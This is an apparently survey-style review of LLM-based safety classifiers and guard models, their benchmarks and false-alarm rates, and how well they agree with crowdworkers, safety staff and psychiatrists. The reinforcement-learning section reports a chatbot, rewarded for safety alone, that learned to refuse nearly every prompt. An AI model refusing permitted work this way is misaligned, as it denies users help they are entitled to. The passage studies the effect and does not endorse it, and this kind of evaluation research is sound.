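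Long replies can also get higher scores than they deserve. Soda-Eval reports signs of this in GPT-4's labels for engagement. Most of the replies GPT-4 faulted were unhelpful or vague, such as "ok" or "sure", though a friend might well say "sure" in a real conversation. Small judges trained on such labels can learn the same preference. After training, Phi-3-mini improved more at explaining the engagement faults GPT-4 had labeled than at explaining less subjective ones. *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* (2024) tried to correct a GPT-4 judge for the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each response.

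When a judge compares two replies, their order in the prompt can affect the result. Wang and colleagues list this position bias among the known problems with judges. Developers usually deal with it by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same reply wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons, but it also produces ties, which judges otherwise seldom output.

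Wang and colleagues corrected the judge's scores to account for generous and harsh raters. The correction keeps the judge's ranking of one user's replies but replaces the scores with ones that match the distribution of that user's past ratings. For example, if a judge gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a quarter of the user's past ratings were 3, a quarter were 4 and half were 5, the corrected scores are 3, 4, 5 and 5.

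Because the correction doesn't change the order of the scores, it cannot make the judge better at identifying which of a user's replies was best. It could also hide real progress, since applying it separately to an old chatbot and a much better new one would give both the same spread of scores. To compare chatbots, Wang and colleagues instead convert every chatbot's scores using the same reference distribution for each user, so one chatbot can still score higher than another.

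## Safety classifiers built on large language models, 2023–2026

Most of the filters available to chatbot developers in early 2023 were trained on website comments. Chatbot users mostly write questions and instructions instead, and a harmful request can be polite. In late 2023, developers began fine-tuning large language models into guard models, which take a written list of harm categories together with the conversation and label a message safe or unsafe.

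### Older classifiers on real chatbot traffic

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the older tools performed. The researchers collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, through a public website in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages, except those whose automatic scores indicated they were almost certainly harmless, and about 7% were toxic. In a trial with 720 messages, the researchers agreed 96% of the time, but because so few messages were toxic, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.7.

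| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comment data | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

The last three rows use the same model, so the differences between them come from the training data. Of the six older datasets, ConvAbuse, which contains abuse aimed at chatbots, gave the best F1, 51.6, and training on it alone worked better than training on all six together. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar advantage for conversational text in 2018.

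Perspective's recall of 2.7% partly reflects the threshold of 0.7, which its website recommended. Lin and colleagues had also used Perspective to reduce labelling work by setting aside messages that scored below about 0.04. In their trial, only one of 48 toxic messages scored that low. Most toxic messages therefore scored higher than most harmless ones, but far below 0.7. A threshold of 0.04 would have caught nearly all the toxic messages, but fewer than one in five of the messages it flagged would have been toxic.

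### How a guard model works

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, in its version with 7 billion parameters, to act as a filter. Its input has four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. A numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers.
3. The conversation.
4. The format of the answer.

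The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it adds the numbers of the categories on the next line. The probability of the first word serves as the score. Researchers often rescale it so that the two options add up to 1:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.68, the score is 0.31.

The user and the chatbot get separate verdicts because users usually ask for information and chatbots usually provide it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot replies "Go to the zoo, steal one." The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning.

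Llama Guard's six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The category descriptions include policy decisions. For example, when someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is supportive.

Inan and colleagues built their training data from opening messages in a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study harmful requests, and had a Llama model reply to them. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies, a quarter of which went into the test set. Slightly under half of the users' messages were unsafe, and only 89 concerned self-harm.

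The researchers also wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it received, not just the one it had learned, so in some training examples they deleted the category that a message violated and changed the label to "safe". For example, a message about buying illegal drugs is safe under a policy that covers only weapons.

They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall.

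| Classifier | Own test, user messages | Own test, replies | OpenAI's moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard has a large lead on Meta's own test partly because the same people labelled the training and test data under the same policy. Perspective also has no category for weapons. On the two outside datasets, Llama Guard did about as well as OpenAI's service or slightly better. AUPRC depends on how common harmful messages are, so Llama Guard's lower score on ToxicChat doesn't mean that it ranked messages much worse there. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.5 on Meta's test and about 0.07 on ToxicChat.

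Changing the prompt slightly raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's data, from 0.837 with its own categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's, and to 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples of each category.

### Where different tests draw the line

A guard model can score poorly on a test because the test uses a stricter or looser definition of harm than the model does. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba that addresses this with a third label, "controversial", alongside "safe" and "unsafe". Developers can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

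To find controversial examples, the team split its 1.19 million training examples in half. On each half it trained a stricter and a more lenient model by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. It labelled an example controversial when the two models disagreed. Many of the original labels came from a vote among other Qwen models, which achieved an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set.

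The table gives F1 for the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on users' messages in English.

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average over seven tests | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Qwen3Guard's headline average in its report is 90.0, but that figure uses the better mode for each test, and a developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model that averaged 87.0 without a choice of modes. The third label is still useful to a developer who knows how strict the product should be.

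The Qwen3Guard Technical Report claims support for 119 languages, though almost half of the training data was in Chinese or English, and machine translation added 15 more languages. For the rest, Qwen3Guard depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. It did fairly well on RTP-LX, a test of harmful prompts in many languages. In strict mode, its F1 score was 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 over 30 less widely tested languages. WildGuard, an earlier guard model, scored 93.9 in English but averaged only 37.5 over the same 30 languages.

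### Policies at run time and reasoning before the verdict

Llama Guard could accept a new policy in its prompt, but it had been trained on only one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models trained to apply any policy the developer supplies. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can change the policy by editing its text, without new labels or training. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice on how to write a policy and how long to make it.

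OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy.

| Model | All policies correct | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% | 76.7 |

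An accuracy of 46.3% on all policies at once can reflect much higher accuracy on each one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the mistakes were independent, the model would have been right about 93% of the time on each. The extra training clearly helped with applying several policies at once, but it added less than three points to the larger model's score on ToxicChat.

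OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's own products use small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower model, and sometimes run that model in the background while the user carries on. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy, so moderators shouldn't treat it as a reliable explanation of the verdict.

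By August 2026, Singh, Doshi and colleagues had fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 into a safety classifier for Nvidia, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026). The model judges text and images in 12 languages, accepts custom policies, and can either answer directly or reason first. Its training data combined pictures and messages labelled by Nvidia's staff, existing safety datasets, harmless documents and charts, and synthetic examples of rare harms. A large Qwen model wrote the sample reasoning, and a smaller one shortened it.

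Reasoning did not improve this model's average F1 across nine custom policies, which was 0.85 with or without it. With reasoning, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for a policy about games but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for one about film. A verdict without reasoning took an average of 33 milliseconds per text, and Singh and colleagues recommend this mode when speed matters. They see reasoning mainly as a help for people who review decisions.

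On three English tests of users' messages, Nemotron averaged 0.85 and Qwen3Guard 0.89. In other languages, the two were level on users' messages, and Nemotron led on replies by 0.847 to 0.817. That lead comes from one part of a dataset called Multilingual Aegis, and Nemotron's harm categories are adapted from Aegis. Without that part, Qwen3Guard is slightly ahead on both users' messages and replies.

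### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

Most chatbots show a reply word by word, so checking only the finished text is too late to stop users from seeing harmful content. One version of Qwen3Guard scores each token as it appears. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) instead attaches a small classifier to the chatbot itself. This classifier uses the numbers that the chatbot's layers have already computed for each token, so it doesn't need a second large model. It added at most 2.3% to response time on a chatbot with 122 billion parameters. The best versions averaged an F1 of 0.836 on users' messages, about the same as Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version.

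Of the unsafe replies that PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. It may partly be reacting to the user's request rather than detecting unsafe text early, because the chatbot's internal numbers, which PGuard reads, also reflect the request. Its false alarms also suggest this. On replies to harmless questions that look dangerous, from the OR-Bench test, PGuard's versions wrongly flagged between 6.5% and 12.3%, while five of the six separate guard models in the comparison flagged less than 1.5%.

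### Using a guard model to train a chatbot

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. One chatbot was rewarded whenever Qwen3Guard judged its reply safe. Another got a helpfulness score from a different model, with a large penalty for unsafe replies and a smaller one for refusals. The team graded the chatbots with WildGuard and a large Qwen model to avoid using the same classifier for training and evaluation.

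| Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by the Qwen model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The chatbot trained only for safety learned to refuse almost everything, a problem Bai and colleagues had also encountered in 2022. Refusing was often reasonable, since about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, but nothing in the reward encouraged the chatbot to answer the rest. The combined reward avoided this problem and slightly improved the chatbot's results on a general test of helpfulness. Its effect on safety is less certain, because the two graders' scores differed by almost 12 points.

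### DSTC12: translated conversations and local norms

The second task of the 2025 competition, which Mendonça and colleagues organised, tested safety classifiers across languages and cultures. Entrants had to score chatbot replies for seven hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate.

The organisers supplied about 213,000 messages for training, taken from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and two similar datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate the messages from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

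The multilingual test used 552 English examples and their translations. Of the English examples, 325 came from Soda-Eval, with GPT-4 labels that a person then checked. In the other 227, a harmful request referred back to something earlier in the conversation. Several language models wrote the replies, GPT-4o labelled them, and a person reviewed only those labelled unsafe. Harmful replies that GPT-4o missed could therefore have stayed in the test labelled "safe". Speakers of each language checked GPT-4o-mini's translations and found that some had changed whether a reply was safe. The organisers retranslated these with GPT-4o.

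The cultural test had 437 examples based on SafeWorld, a dataset of customs and laws from 50 countries. The organisers made its labels in four steps:

1. GPT-4o decided whether breaking a particular custom or law would be a safety problem.
2. If so, six language models wrote replies to a question about that situation.
3. GPT-4o decided whether each reply involved the violation.
4. One graduate student in computational linguistics checked the labels.

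Two teams entered. Team 2 prompted Qwen2.5-7B. Team 3 didn't describe its method, but its file names suggest it fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on the training data. The baseline was Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters, using the probability it gave to "unsafe" as its first word as the score. All figures are ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Entry | Translated conversations | Cultural test | Official average |
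|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 | 0.905 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 | 0.808 |
| Baseline | 0.810 | 0.513 | 0.777 |

Team 3 won easily because the official average gave the cultural test no more weight than a single language. The team's score of 0.965 is strong for general hazards, but the test conversations were translated, so they contain little of the slang or coded language that people in each country would use.

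On the cultural test, none of the entries did better than guessing. With 437 examples, random scores would produce a ROC-AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, even if safe and unsafe replies were equally common. The organisers suggest that fine-tuning may have made the entrants' models forget cultural knowledge that the baseline still had. The results don't support this, because the baseline's ROC-AUC of 0.513 is also within the range expected from guessing.

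Bad labels could explain part of the failure. One student cannot know the customs of 50 countries, and GPT-4o made most of the decisions. If a share e of the labels in a balanced test are wrong at random, the measured ROC-AUC is:

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true ROC-AUC − 0.5)

A classifier with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would still score 0.74 if a fifth of the labels were wrong. Random mistakes would have to affect nearly half the labels to bring a good classifier's score down to chance. A mismatch in what counts as unsafe seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4o labelled each reply against a specific custom or law, while the baseline applied a general list of serious hazards, which often doesn't include breaking a local custom. The test shows that these classifiers cannot detect this kind of violation from their general training. The test is too small to rank the three entries or to compare countries,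 and it doesn't show whether a guard model would succeed if given the local rules.

### False alarms on harmless requests

*PGuard* compares how often guard models flag harmless messages from four sources. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that look dangerous, Alpaca contains simple instructions, and WildChat contains real people's messages to a chatbot.

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
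|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The measured false-alarm rate depends more on the choice of harmless messages than on the choice of model. Every guard model has a very low rate on Alpaca and a much higher one on WildChat. Real messages are harder to certify as harmless, so some of the WildChat flags may be correct. Still, at even the lowest WildChat rate, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one flag if false alarms were independent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster around certain subjects, so some users would see many and others none.

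Most of the guard models flagged replies less often than users' messages. Qwen3Guard flagged 3.9% of the WildChat replies and 13.0% of the messages. A developer who checks only the replies would therefore interrupt fewer harmless conversations but depend on the chatbot to handle doubtful requests well.

A classifier can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags too little and misses harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of them, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful items. All four guard models had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma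 missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Hu combines the two kinds of error into one cost:

cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × w × miss rate

Classifiers can be compared by their average error per message, with each error weighted by how bad it is and a false alarm counting as 1. If 5% of messages are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, which has more false alarms but far fewer misses. With no filter it is only 0.05, so having no filter would be better than using either model. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.36 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.50 with no filter. The best choice therefore depends on how the developer weighs misses against false alarms as much as on the models.

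Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but Górski and colleagues found that a threshold that suits one set of messages may not suit another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors, including Llama Guard 3, to flag 1% of harmless opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. Keeping false alarms at 1% on LMSYS-Chat required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

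Many published comparisons use a default threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does so because developers often don't know how common harmful messages will be, and it also reports AUPRC, which covers all thresholds. But a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With the constant of 9 that suited Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It makes thresholds easier to interpret, but doesn't change the order of the messages, so it cannot help a model separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

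### Perspective API and the results that depend on it

For years, researchers measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a free tool that Google Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

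The score measured something narrower than the safety of a chatbot. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the conversation around it. Its annotators were told that a comment could count as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, while the public definition required both. A score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of people would object or that the comment was especially severe. Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is very unlike normal traffic. The scores also varied between languages. An abusive word in Hindi got 0.10, while the same insult in English got 0.97.

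Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, and users could not ask for an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts, with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A new model could therefore seem safer than an old one only because its developers had tested it later.

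*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) advised researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stop after 31 December 2026, so researchers will no longer be able to use it to rescore outputs. Jigsaw says that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and that it will not help users move to another.

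Perspective's closure doesn't make earlier findings false. Welbl and colleagues' comparison of models with and without filters still holds, for example, because they scored both in the same study. But nobody will be able to score a new chatbot and compare it with their published figures. Studies that scored text with Perspective but didn't release the text will be impossible to check. ToxicChat used Perspective to help select messages for people to label, so nobody will be able to repeat that selection on new data.

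Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to score new ones. The archive contains each text's record number instead of the text itself, so some scores will become unusable as the original posts disappear.

The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The model name for OpenAI's moderation service always points to the latest version, which can change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard have downloadable weights that stay the same, but their outputs also depend on the policy in the prompt, and researchers seldom track changes to that policy. To make such scores repeatable, researchers would have to report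 the exact model, the full policy text and the threshold.

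## Agreement with human raters, moderators and clinicians, 2023–2026

F1 scores and correlations measure how closely a classifier matches a set of labels, so they depend on who did the labeling. Most of the labels so far came from crowdworkers, researchers or company staff, who often disagreed among themselves. The seven annotators in 2021, for example, had a kappa of 0.1. Since 2023, researchers have looked more closely at disagreement among crowdworkers, safety staff and clinicians.

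### What a majority label hides

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more to see how opinions were spread. In the conversations, people had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA into unsafe replies. For one set of 990 conversations, 173 people in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For another set of 350, 123 people in the United States rated every conversation. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 of these people, some of whom had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

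Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. A single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts on the 350 conversations were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. Two raters who both called a conversation unsafe may have had different reasons, such as a danger to life for one and a political opinion for the other.

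Suppose 40% of people would call a certain conversation unsafe. A panel of three random raters would give it a majority label of "unsafe" about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. With 104 raters, the majority label would be "unsafe" less than 2% of the time. The larger panel's label is much more stable, but a label of "safe" leaves out of the classifier's training data the fact that 40% of people objected. Wulczyn and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by training on the fraction of raters who saw an attack.

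Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters of the same race or ethnicity agreed with one another. The 22 Latino raters agreed significantly more than other groups on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. When agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, the 25 white raters agreed significantly more and the 13 multiracial raters significantly less. The two measures can give different results because a group that calls nearly everything safe can mostly choose the same answer but agree little more than chance would predict. The groups are small, so a few unusual raters could change the results.

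### Crowdworkers and safety staff

Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

The disagreement is so one-sided that most of it must come from a difference in strictness rather than careless work. The experts wrote the rating guidelines and oversaw safety evaluations, so they probably recognized policy violations that the public would not notice or mind. The majority rule also makes the crowd look more lenient, because a conversation that troubled 45% of raters counts as safe.

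A gap of this size can make a good classifier look poor. The researchers aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations were unsafe. If the experts labelled exactly half unsafe, the crowd's majority agreed on only 20 of every 50 of those, and kappa between the two sets of labels was about 0.32. A classifier that copied the experts perfectly would then have an F1 of 1.00 against the experts' labels, but an F1 of 0.54 and a precision of 40% against the crowd's.

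These are among the few published figures on professionals, and the experts were not full-time moderators. Because the five other experts checked an existing label, the data don't measure how often experts would disagree if each worked alone. The conversations were also provocative, so 34% is probably higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. Little public research has measured how closely safety classifiers match working moderators.

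### Do longer definitions help?

One way to reduce disagreement is to write rules detailed enough to settle most doubtful cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried this at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They call each set of rules a constitution. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, with required elements, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. Language models helped write the constitutions. When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, the researchers looked for the gap in the rules and filled it.

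Each constitution requires two labels. "Intent" means that someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means that harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. A summary of an abusive forum thread can contain harmful material even if nobody tried to cause or obtain harm.

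Four people labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using the full constitutions. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of these people with three language models given the same constitutions. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for intent.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
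| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models agreed much more often about non-violent crime. For harassment, the difference was only about two of the 392 conversations. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models and found two common human mistakes. Annotators put a conversation in one category and missed others that also applied, and they reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, instead of following the rules.

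The researchers next tested the models on WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged and 1,000 that looked harmless, and weighted the results to match the proportions in real traffic. Each model labelled every conversation once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about intent per 1,000 conversations, first with the paragraph and then with the constitution.

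| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Disagreement fell in every case, by a factor of 57 for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed most often. In 93% of its disagreements about whether a conversation had either kind of harm, it flagged something Opus did not, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exception that followed in the rules.

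Some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations. The constitutions exclude some content that the short definitions caught, such as fiction with no real target and hostility towards the chatbot. Some of the harassment results under the constitution rest on as few as 16 positive cases. If two models each flagged a different conversation in every 1,000, they would disagree on only two per 1,000 without agreeing on any harmful conversation. A chance-corrected figure, or the overlap between the flagged conversations, would be a better test of agreement.

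The study also cannot show whether longer definitions helped people, because the human annotators worked only from the full constitutions. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep such a long document in mind while labelling. This is plausible, but a second group of annotators with one-paragraph definitions would have tested it.

Even with longer rules, the strongest models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had 191 disagreements on WildChat. In most of those that researchers checked by hand, each model relied on a different passage of the same document. Role-play about real people was the largest group, followed by slurs quoted for educational purposes. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

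Agreement between models and people also varies with the subject. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies in South Asian languages and found an average kappa of 0.64. The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, which probably raised agreement. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language-model judges agreed with human raters between 62% and 71% of the time overall, but every judge was below 60% on self-harm.

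### Moderating therapy

A client may need to talk about self-harm with a good counsellor. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation models on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between humans. An earlier research team had rated 154 of them as high quality because the counsellor showed empathy and focused on the client's point of view. It had rated the other 104 as low quality because the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice.

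OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the material, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. The other two models have no such category. Counsellors give advice as part of their job, so the difference mostly reflects what each company chose to prohibit.

Kim and colleagues expected more flags on the low-quality sessions, but they do not report flag rates for the two groups separately, so the study does not directly show whether this happened. The totals are still low enough to rule out two of the models as judges of quality. If the percentages are shares of transcripts, OpenAI's model flagged about five transcripts and ShieldGemma about three. Even if every flag had been on a low-quality session, OpenAI's model would have found only 5% of those sessions.

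Llama Guard is harder to rule out this way, because it flagged about 72 transcripts. Its flags might happen to correlate with counselling quality, since a counsellor who gives instructions is more likely to give specialised advice. But it would also penalise a good counsellor who recommends that a client see a doctor about their medication.

The researchers tested whether the models could find harmful or inappropriate remarks by counsellors. Two of them labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's harm categories. Both labelled the first 25 low-quality transcripts, with a kappa of 0.64, and then they divided up the rest. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a model does not flag, with chance at 0.5. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported recall and balanced accuracy.

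| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 8.6% | 3.4% | 0.526 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.514 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 32.5% | 0.509 |
| Mistral, trained on counselling data | 51.4% | 35.0% | 0.582 |

Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless material at almost the same rate, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a counsellor had done harm. Kim and colleagues' own classifier, a version of Mistral trained on answers to mental health questions, detected more of the harm but also raised the most false alarms.

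Llama Guard's reported overall flag rate of 28% is lower than both its recall and its false-positive rate, which is impossible if all three describe the same items. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Researchers, not clinicians, assigned the labels. They followed OpenAI's policy, under which ordinary advice is not a violation, so the scoring penalized Llama Guard for applying its own rules. Even so, none of the results support using a general moderation model to judge how well a chatbot supports someone in distress.

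### When psychiatrists disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

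The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The psychiatrists' agreement was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

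The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist, who gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, said in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither opinion.

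Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings hides real differences in clinical philosophy, and that developers should preserve the disagreement. The interviews support this for boundaries. For other qualities, some of the disagreement may only reflect differences in strictness, because one psychiatrist's average was about half a point higher than another's. Developers could correct for that by adjusting each rater's scores, as the 2026 study of chatbot users' satisfaction did. This would not help with boundaries, because the strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every reply the same score, leaving almost no ranking to recover.

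An intraclass correlation also falls when the items are alike, so even careful raters would have a low one if most of the replies were of similar quality. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each philosophy is in the profession.

Berlin and Swanda would deal with the same disagreement by writing a rule. Requiring chatbots to always say they are not professionals would probably bring the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries much closer together, but it would not show whether the reminder helps suicidal users or drives them away. Developers have to choose some rule for a filter to apply. High agreement afterwards is evidence that people understood the rule, not that the rule was good.

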